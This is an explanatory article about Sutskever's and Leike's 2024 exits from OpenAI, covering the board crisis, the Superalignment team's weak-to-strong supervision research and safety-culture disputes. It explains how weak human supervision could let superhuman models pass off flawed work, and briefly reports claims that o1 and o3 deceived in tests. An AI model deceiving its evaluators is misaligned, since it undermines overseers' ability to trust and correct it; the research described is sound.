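# Cade Metz's Reporting on Ilya Sutskever's Departure from OpenAI and the End of Its Superalignment Team (2024)

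## OpenAI before May 2024: the board crisis and the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 14 May 2024 Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that Sutskever was leaving. Jan Leike, who ran the company's Superalignment team with him, resigned at the same time. Within days Leike had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to safety, and the company had dissolved the team. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. That November the company's board, with Sutskever voting in favour, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days.

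Metz is a technology correspondent who covers AI for the Times. Before that, he wrote for Wired and was US editor of The Register, a British technology news site, according to *Cade Metz*, a short biography from the Computer History Museum. His first book, *Genius Makers* (2021), is about the researchers behind deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and is the basis of today's AI. They include Sutskever, who built the image-recognition network AlexNet with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto in 2012. AlexNet's success persuaded much of the field that deep learning worked.

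Metz covered the board crisis from the start. His Times colleague Mike Isaac recalled in *The Fight Over the Future of OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, that Metz heard of Altman's dismissal seconds before OpenAI announced it. On 22 November 2023, Metz was the guest on *Inside the Coup at OpenAI*, an episode of the Times podcast The Daily.

### A company under a nonprofit board

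OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system able to do the intellectual work that people can do, benefits all of humanity. Research towards AGI turned out to need far more money, mostly for computing, than a nonprofit could easily raise, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. OpenAI wrote that the mission would come ahead of returns for investors and that the nonprofit's board would control the company.

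Microsoft became the largest investor, investing $1 billion at first and committing $13 billion by late 2023. In return, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, it got a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its initial investment, but no seat on the nonprofit's board. According to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, the bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove board members, and the board was accountable only to itself.

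By the autumn of 2023, departures had cut the board from nine members to six. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were founders. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University think tank; and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, and the investors had no vote. They did have informal power, because Microsoft could withhold the computing resources that OpenAI's technology ran on, as Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis.

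OpenAI has since reorganised under a structure it announced on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the nonprofit as the OpenAI Foundation and the business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to advance its stated mission.

### The board crisis, 16 to 29 November 2023

The fullest account of the crisis is a Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 25 people, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. According to that account, Sutskever and the three outside directors held a 15-minute video call on Thursday 16 November and voted to dismiss Altman. They didn't tell him or Brockman because they feared that Altman would rally his network against them if he found out.

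At about noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, expecting only Sutskever, but the outside directors were there too. Minutes later the board announced his removal on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2023). It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he quit that evening, followed by three senior researchers. In a call that afternoon, company executives accused the directors of putting OpenAI's survival at risk. Toner replied that the destruction of the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". Her position was defensible given how OpenAI had defined a director's duty, but it did not calm the executives, who told the board to resign that night or they would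 all quit.

On Saturday, D'Angelo and McCauley called Altman and asked him to help steady the company. More than two dozen supporters, including Murati, gathered at his house to press for his return, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, raised the possibility of hiring him. The directors were now willing to consider taking Altman back if they could add new members able to keep him in check, but Sunday's talks broke down over who those members should be. That evening the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Shortly before midnight, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman.

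By Monday morning more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter demanding Altman's reinstatement and saying that they might follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal three days earlier, signed it too. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote in a post on X that Fortune (2023) reproduced, adding that he had never meant to harm OpenAI.

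The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat and would accept an independent investigation. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. The change became official on 29 November, as Rachel Metz (2023), who covered OpenAI for Bloomberg and is not Cade Metz, reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*. Altman told staff in a message that day that he bore Sutskever "zero ill will" and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at the company. Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) described Sutskever's future at OpenAI as uncertain. The investigation ended in March 2024, finding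 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

### How Metz explained Sutskever's part

Within days of the ouster, Metz offered an explanation in the Times for why Sutskever had turned on Altman. The News International's *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI* (2023) relayed his report at length. Three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking told Metz that Sutskever increasingly feared OpenAI's technology could be dangerous and thought Altman was paying too little attention to the risk. Two of them said he also resented his shrinking role. Altman had recently promoted Jakub Pachocki, a researcher who had worked below Sutskever, to a position alongside him. Metz connected both grievances to an older split in the AI world between people who see a vast business opportunity and people who worry about moving too fast.

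The sources were anonymous, and Sutskever could not comment because the paper had failed to reach him. The report also contains a piece of evidence that sits awkwardly with the safety explanation: a message told employees on the Saturday that the dismissal had nothing to do with the company's safety practices, among other things. Both could be true. A director can worry about where a technology is heading without alleging any particular breach. But the message is a reason not to treat the crisis as a straightforward vote on safety. (The report also dated OpenAI's for-profit arm to 2018, a year too early.)

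Later coverage described a more personal conflict. According to the Times reconstruction, Sutskever believed that Altman was bad-mouthing the board to company executives, and after the October promotion he told several directors that he might quit. His lawyer called the claim that he had threatened to quit "categorically false". The Columbia Journalism Review described other theories, including a quarrel over a paper in which Toner had praised a rival company, Anthropic, and a rumoured research advance called Q*, which several sources played down. It concluded that the people who wanted to accelerate AI research appeared to have won. That conclusion holds only if the directors and Altman were fighting over speed. Nobody outside could confirm this in 2023, because Sutskever's memo to the board, which accused Altman of lying, was not yet public.

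### The Superalignment team

Metz also reported that as Sutskever saw the power of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, he helped create a new team to keep future versions from doing harm.

The team worked on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In 2023 developers did this mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

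People could not reliably rate the work of a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any person. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the model is answering questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Training on that reviewer's ratings would teach the model to produce work that looks right to the reviewer but may be wrong. More careful raters would not solve this, so researchers treat it as a separate problem from training a chatbot to behave well.

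OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team on 5 July, with Sutskever and Leike, the company's head of alignment, as its joint leaders. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. Leike interpreted this as by mid-2027 in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement. Other groups remained responsible for making current products such as ChatGPT safer.

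The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of compute to have it do most of the research. It first needed to be able to trust such a system, so it proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems, and automating the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the models. As a final check, it would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI's standard for success was that the solution had to come with evidence that convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers.

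The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the resources but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. Leike argued that year that current researchers may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. In his view, they have to align the next generation of models, which is much easier, and those models can help with the generation after. Whether that works depends on how well a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system, which the team tried to measure in its first paper.

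### The weak-to-strong experiment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, whose authors included both team leaders, came out in December 2023, two weeks after Sutskever left the board. Nobody could then study people supervising a superhuman model, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

They first trained the small model on a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do the task at its best. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

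PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the small model scores 60% and the large model at its best scores 90%. If the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap, and the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one.

One might naively expect a PGR of 0, since the training rewards the student for copying the teacher, including its errors. The hope was that a large model had already learned the relevant knowledge from its initial training on huge amounts of text, so weak labels would only have to indicate which task to perform.

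Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute differed by up to a factor of ten million. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers also made a simple change to the training objective, adding a term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions even where they contradicted the teacher's. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's summary for general readers, put the resulting performance between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

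Results on the other two tasks were worse. On chess puzzles, the smallest teachers gave a PGR close to zero, though it helped to have each model teach a slightly larger one. When the task was to train reward models for ChatGPT, the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is the most troubling result in the paper, because RLHF relies on reward models to carry human judgement into the final system. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

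They also acknowledged two limits of the analogy. A future model will have learned a great deal about how people think, so human errors may be easier for it to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4. GPT-4's training text also contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, which may have made its ability unusually easy to draw out, and no such text exists for abilities beyond the human level. The student did pick up some of its teacher's mistakes. When the gap between the two was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the bad labels more closely.

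OpenAI released the code and offered $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman systems. Later work has mostly added conditions to the result. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived theoretical limits that depend on the quality of the weak teacher and warned against training the student for too long. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) found, across hundreds of language-model checkpoints, that the effect appears only after enough initial training.

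## Metz's report of 14 May 2024 and the reasons for Sutskever's exit

Sutskever kept his title of chief scientist after he lost his board seat, but he dropped out of public view, and "where is Ilya?" became a running joke online. On 14 May 2024 he announced on X that he was leaving OpenAI, and the company published a blog post about it. The day before, OpenAI had unveiled GPT-4o, a model that works with text, audio and images.

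Metz reported in The New York Times that Sutskever had never really returned to work after the board crisis. Engadget's *OpenAI co-founder and Chief Scientist Ilya Sutskever is leaving the company* repeated this. Metz also reported that Jakub Pachocki would replace Sutskever, and that Leike had resigned too, with John Schulman, another co-founder, taking over Leike's role. Pachocki, a researcher whose promotion the previous October had reportedly upset Sutskever, had led the development of GPT-4 and of OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2.

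The news about Leike was probably the most valuable part of the report. Sutskever and OpenAI had announced Sutskever's exit, so any outlet could write about it. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, a commenter in the thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* cited the Times's reporting on Leike and Schulman and could not find the information anywhere else. Leike soon confirmed his resignation on X.

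Rachel Metz's separate report for Bloomberg, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2024), covered Sutskever's departure the same evening.

### Two friendly farewells

Neither Sutskever nor Altman mentioned a dispute. In his post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, Sutskever called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati. He said he was leaving for a "very personally meaningful" project but gave no details. Altman called him "one of the greatest minds of our generation".

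Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman six months before praising his leadership. He may have praised Altman out of politeness or because of a contract. At the time, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company, and several people on LessWrong assumed that Sutskever had signed one. But such an agreement would explain silence better than praise. One commenter pointed out that Sutskever could have kept his doubts to himself without vouching for OpenAI's safety, and that if he didn't believe what he wrote, it reflected badly on him.

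Geoffrey Hinton, who had built AlexNet with Sutskever, told Bloomberg in June that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, had wanted significant resources spent on it, while people interested in profits, like Altman, had not. But Hinton did not work at OpenAI, and his remark about a split inside the company doesn't explain why Sutskever resigned when he did.

### Whether he ever went back to work

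A LessWrong commenter almost immediately disputed the line about Sutskever's absence, writing that, as far as they knew, he had stayed away from the offices but had been working remotely. The commenter cited a Vox article, and other reports also described him as co-leading the Superalignment team remotely.

A week after Metz's report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, gave the opposite account. People familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that Sutskever had no access to it after Thanksgiving (23 November 2023) and played no part in directing it. If they were right, Sutskever was the team's co-leader in name only for more than half of its existence.

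Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. Kahn also made what I think is a minor error in dating Leike's resignation to Friday 17 May, which was the day Leike published his criticisms.

 The team had only about 25 members, and they would have known whether one of their leaders was taking part.

They could not say what else he might have done at OpenAI. The credits for GPT-4o list him under "additional leadership", according to another commenter on the LessWrong thread, although that could reflect work from before the board crisis. Metz's claim is therefore well supported for the Superalignment team, but it is still unknown whether Sutskever did any other research for the company in those months.

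### How LessWrong received the report

The thread's original poster thought the early coverage, including the Times piece, had few details, and called the reasons for the two resignations unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI". Readers had theories about the timing but no evidence for them. Some suspected a six-month notice period, because the resignation came almost exactly six months after Altman's dismissal. Another replied that Sutskever had been on the winning side that day and had no reason to give notice. Others thought that OpenAI had used the GPT-4o launch to drown out the news, or that Sutskever had waited to see the model released.

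One commenter warned that Cade Metz had written the article. Many LessWrong readers knew Metz from his reporting on Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote under that pen name and whose blog, Slate Star Codex, was popular on the forum. Alexander took the blog down in 2020 because Metz planned to publish his real name. The Times published Metz's article, including the name, in 2021. A second commenter accused Metz of forcing his subjects into hostile narratives.

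A third commenter complained instead about Metz's competence. In January 2020, when Metz was contacting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, this commenter read his work and advised people not to talk to him because he made obvious mistakes. The commenter's example was a sentence from a 2018 article on smarter-than-human AI. This judgement is harder to dismiss as a grudge because it came before the quarrel over Alexander.

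The person who had posted the original warning still thought the article was "probably true", and guessed that Metz had written it just because AI was his beat. Someone else reasonably asked readers who saw only hostility in Metz or the Times to consider whether "defensive tribal instincts" were clouding their judgement. Metz's record is a good reason to check his interpretations, but this report contained very few, and the people concerned soon confirmed both resignations.

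The Times was also suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, in a case filed in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models. Readers should know about that conflict of interest, though it has no obvious bearing on whether Sutskever had been coming to work.

### The memos against Altman

Much better evidence about Sutskever's quarrel with Altman came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* covered the deposition once it became public.

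Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the three outside directors in 2023. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. The directors had asked him to collect supporting screenshots, and he sent them the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He had also written a second memo, critical of Brockman.

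The deposition also showed that most of the first memo's screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Mira Murati, and that Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had never asked Kwon. He admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. In another passage, he alleged that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people the memo named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand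 knowledge".

Secondhand evidence can still be accurate, and Murati directly witnessed some of what she described. Sutskever also testified to one complaint from his own experience, that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. This partly supports Metz's 2023 report about Pachocki's promotion, although Metz's sources described resentment and Sutskever described being misled.

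Dario Amodei, a senior researcher who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, also put such accusations against Altman in writing. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described his documents and Sutskever's memos in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", and some directors had taken it as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role. Amodei is a second source for the accusations, but he runs one of OpenAI's main competitors.

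### Sutskever's testimony and Altman's answer

Sutskever testified for about an hour at the trial in Oakland, California, on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's dishonesty for the board. In his deposition he made a slightly weaker claim, that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but that it had not been feasible until departures from the board left Altman without an obviously friendly majority.

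In court, Sutskever confirmed the accusation that Altman had lied and explained why it mattered to him. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quoted him as saying that an environment in which executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal". Reuters reported that he counted safe AGI among those goals. This helps to reconcile the safety fears that Metz reported in 2023 with the message to staff that seemed to contradict them. On Sutskever's account, the main charge was dishonesty, and dishonesty at the top made safe AGI harder to achieve. Helen Toner gave a similar explanation in video testimony, saying that there was "no one single cause" and pointing to Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight.

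Sutskever told the court that he signed the letter demanding Altman's return because he was trying to save the company. "I simply cared for it, and I didn't want it to be destroyed," he said. His public regret in November 2023 had sounded to many people like a retraction. Under oath, he stood by his reasons for wanting Altman out but criticised how the board had done it, saying that the directors had rushed, lacked experience and relied on poor legal advice. He had also misjudged the staff, whom he had not expected to feel strongly either way. That weekend he had learned of a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which he opposed. The proposal may have made Altman's return look better, although Sutskever did not give it as his reason for signing.

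Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These interests gave him a reason to protect the company, so if anything they make his testimony against its chief executive more credible. They are a better reason to be cautious about testimony that helped OpenAI, such as his evidence that Musk had never negotiated special promises in return for his donations.

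Altman took the stand the next day and rejected the descriptions of him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, had already testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the rest of the current board. Taylor joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so he could speak about Altman's conduct since then but not about the previous directors' experience with him.

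### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jurors concluded that he had known about the conduct he complained of for longer than that. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its finding and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff promised to appeal.

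The jury therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, a point that Fortune (2026) also stressed. It also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk himself had acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. None of the claims concerned whether Altman had lied to his executives or board in 2023, so the verdict neither clears him of Sutskever's accusations nor supports them.

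### Why Sutskever left

Sutskever's statements about lying and mistrust all explain why he wanted Altman dismissed in 2023, but he gave a different reason for his resignation. When one of Musk's lawyers asked him in the deposition why he had left, he said that he had "a big new vision" and that it "felt more suitable for a new company". He did not mention safety, compute or Altman.

This answer fits his farewell post, which mentioned an unnamed personal project, and the speed with which he started a company afterwards. But it is very short, it comes from a man with billions of dollars in OpenAI shares, and it does not explain why the vision suited a new company better than OpenAI, which he had helped to found. His position at OpenAI offers an obvious explanation. He had lost his board seat and was reportedly cut off from the team he was supposed to lead. A lawyer for OpenAI told the court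 that he had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the ouster, despite attempts to repair the relationship. At least some of this probably influenced him, but he has not said so under oath. The evidence also does not establish the common assumption that he resigned in protest over safety, though he did say at the trial that the Superalignment team's work was the most important at OpenAI "for the long term".

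### Safe Superintelligence

The project turned out to be Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. Its only stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence. Gross left a year later, and Sutskever is now chief executive, with Levy as president.

SSI, which has no revenue, raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and CTech later put its value at $32 billion. By July 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to PitchBook data cited in 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), a Chinese trade report. The report found only 33 people who listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn.

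On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026), the leading maker of AI chips, announced a long-term partnership with SSI and an investment in it. The deal gives SSI access to NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin computing systems and will increase its compute about tenfold. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026) described the resources as vast. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) noted that Bloomberg had reported an investment of $5 billion.

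SSI had no plans to sell AI products in the near future, according to the Chinese report. But a month after the deal, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close. SSI keeps its research secret, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the "new and different kind of research" Sutskever described in his deposition is safer than the work he left at OpenAI.

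## Jan Leike's resignation and his criticism of OpenAI's safety culture

Leike came to OpenAI in 2021 from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because he thought it would be the best place to do alignment research. On Tuesday 14 May 2024, right after Sutskever announced his exit, Leike posted "I resigned" on X. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, reported the post the next morning, when nobody outside knew the reason. Leike's last day was Thursday 16 May, and he explained his reasons in a series of posts on Friday 17 May, according to SecurityWeek's *A Former OpenAI Leader Says Safety Has ‘Taken a Backseat’*. Metz's report of 14 May could therefore include the resignation but not the reasons for it.

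Later accounts often confuse these dates. Fortune (2025) wrote that Leike made his accusations when he "departed for Anthropic in early 2024", but he published them in mid-May and announced his new job on 28 May. The order matters because a critic who already works for a rival has an obvious motive to criticize OpenAI. Some accounts also quote Leike as saying that he "gradually lost trust" in OpenAI's leaders, but the law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, attributes that remark to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. Leike's statement doesn't mention trust or Altman.

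### What Leike claimed

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. In February 2024, Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in" on his plan for a chip venture that would need trillions of dollars. Leike wrote to him, urging him not to give the false impression that the plan had approval. The New Yorker reported this in April 2026, in a passage that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026) reproduces. The message confirms friction with Altman three months before the resignation, although it concerned his candour more than the company's priorities.

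Leike also thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. He listed security, monitoring, preparedness, alignment and several other areas, and doubted that the company was on course to get them right. This is a judgement, and people could disagree about whether OpenAI was doing enough even if they knew how many staff and how much compute it devoted to each area.

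The evidence from OpenAI's later models is mixed. In his blog post *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike wrote that o1 had shown high rates of deception in tests and that o3 "lies a lot". But he rated the alignment of GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, as equal to that of Anthropic's best model at the time. That rating counts against the gloomiest reading of his 2024 warning about alignment, but it doesn't cover security or monitoring.

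Leike's complaint about computing power is the easiest to check, because OpenAI knows what it allocated to each team. It is also milder than many retellings suggest. He wrote that his team had "sometimes" been "struggling for compute" in the previous few months, and he did not mention the 20% pledge. Kahn's sources went further, telling Fortune (2024) that executives routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity.

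The most famous line in Leike's statement was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Records can show whether a model went through a required review before launch. The New Yorker reported that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman did not mention this during many hours of briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach "was kind of completely ignored". Because it was Microsoft that failed to complete the review, the case is mainly evidence of how OpenAI reacted, and a single case cannot establish a pattern over several years.

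Culture is harder to document, and outsiders have to rely on testimony. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and made much the same complaint as Leike. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch, leaving too little room for care. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted AI labs to run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

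Robinson is a good witness because his job was to document what the company did before each launch. He had worked there for three and a half years, so he overlapped with Leike for about a year. Still, people who resign over a company's culture are not very representative of its staff.

Lacking inside evidence, Salib tried to infer why the researchers resigned from what they gave up by leaving. OpenAI had the best models to study, plenty of money and excellent colleagues, so he argued that people who took AI risk seriously would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned safety work. He also rejected the idea that the team had become obsolete, because Leike and Sutskever could have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable.

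The argument is weaker than it looked when Salib published it on 22 May. Six days later, Leike announced that he would continue the same research at Anthropic. He may have thought only that OpenAI was a worse place to do it, not that the company had given up on safety.

### Altman and Brockman's reply

Altman responded to the posts by thanking Leike for his contributions to alignment research and safety culture. "He's right we have a lot more to do," he wrote, and he promised a longer answer. In that answer, he and Brockman thanked Leike again and defended the company's record. They wrote that OpenAI had called for international governance of AGI before this was popular and had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely. In 2023 it had adopted its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for assessing severe risks from new models.

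Altman and Brockman expected future models to use tools and act on people's behalf, and they accepted that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of foundational work. They said there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, so they wanted to learn from the models they were building. This would require "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They added that it was fine if meeting their safety standard delayed a release.

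There is a reasonable case for having safety researchers work with the people building the models, since those who work apart may end up solving the wrong problem. Several AI safety experts told The Information in late May that separating the Superalignment team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start.

As a reply to Leike, though, the statement was incomplete. It answered his worry about the next models with a plan, and partly addressed "shiny products" by allowing for delays. Altman and Brockman gave no figures for the effort going into safety and did not say what they and Leike had disagreed about. They also did not mention compute, the subject of his most checkable complaint. Someone who already thought that products came first might not have been reassured that safety research would now stay so close to product development.

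### Why former staff said so little

Leike was unusual in giving his reasons for resigning. William Saunders, who had left the Superalignment team in February, answered "no comment" when someone on LessWrong asked why he had quit.

On 17 May, the same day as Leike's posts, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported one cause of this silence. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's report that OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements bound departing employees "for the rest of their lives". Even admitting that such an agreement existed would break it.

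The pressure came from how OpenAI paid people. Much of their compensation was in profit participation units, a kind of equity, and for many employees these were worth more than their salary. New staff signed paperwork that gave them 60 days after leaving to sign a "general release" or lose all their units, including vested units they had already earned. A general release is usually a promise not to sue, so few of them thought much about it. When employees resigned, they discovered that the release also contained the non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses.

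Signing did not entirely remove the threat, because former employees could cash out their units only at sales that OpenAI hosted, and the company could exclude them.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had quit because he no longer believed OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he expected his refusal to cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. A person close to the company told Piper they knew of nobody who had refused before him. Leike posted his criticisms one day after leaving, well within the 60 days, so he could have written them before deciding whether to sign. It is unclear whether he ever signed.

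Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision allowing this should not have been in any document. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he added. His assurance that OpenAI had never taken back equity was less reassuring than it sounded, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if everyone signs. Piper then published documents with Altman's signature on them that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Chief executives sometimes sign documents without reading them closely, but Altman had more reason to read these because they governed a large share of his employees' pay.

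Within days OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses. Under its terms, the letter also protected Kokotajlo's equity. Bloomberg reported that the release applied to one-way agreements, which presumably left any mutual ones in force. Outsiders also could not confirm that every former employee had received the letter, because anyone left out would still have been unable to say so.

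This makes the silence of people who left OpenAI before late May 2024 poor evidence that they were happy with its approach to safety. Their silence isn't evidence that they were hiding something alarming either.

### The open letter of June 2024

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, as did two other signatories. Saunders, who had declined to comment a few months earlier, signed by name, as did Carroll Wainwright, who had written when Leike resigned that "no one pushed harder" to make AGI safe. Leike was not among the named signatories. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

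The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than the public about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stop them, and ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. Many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet subject to any regulation. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

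- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

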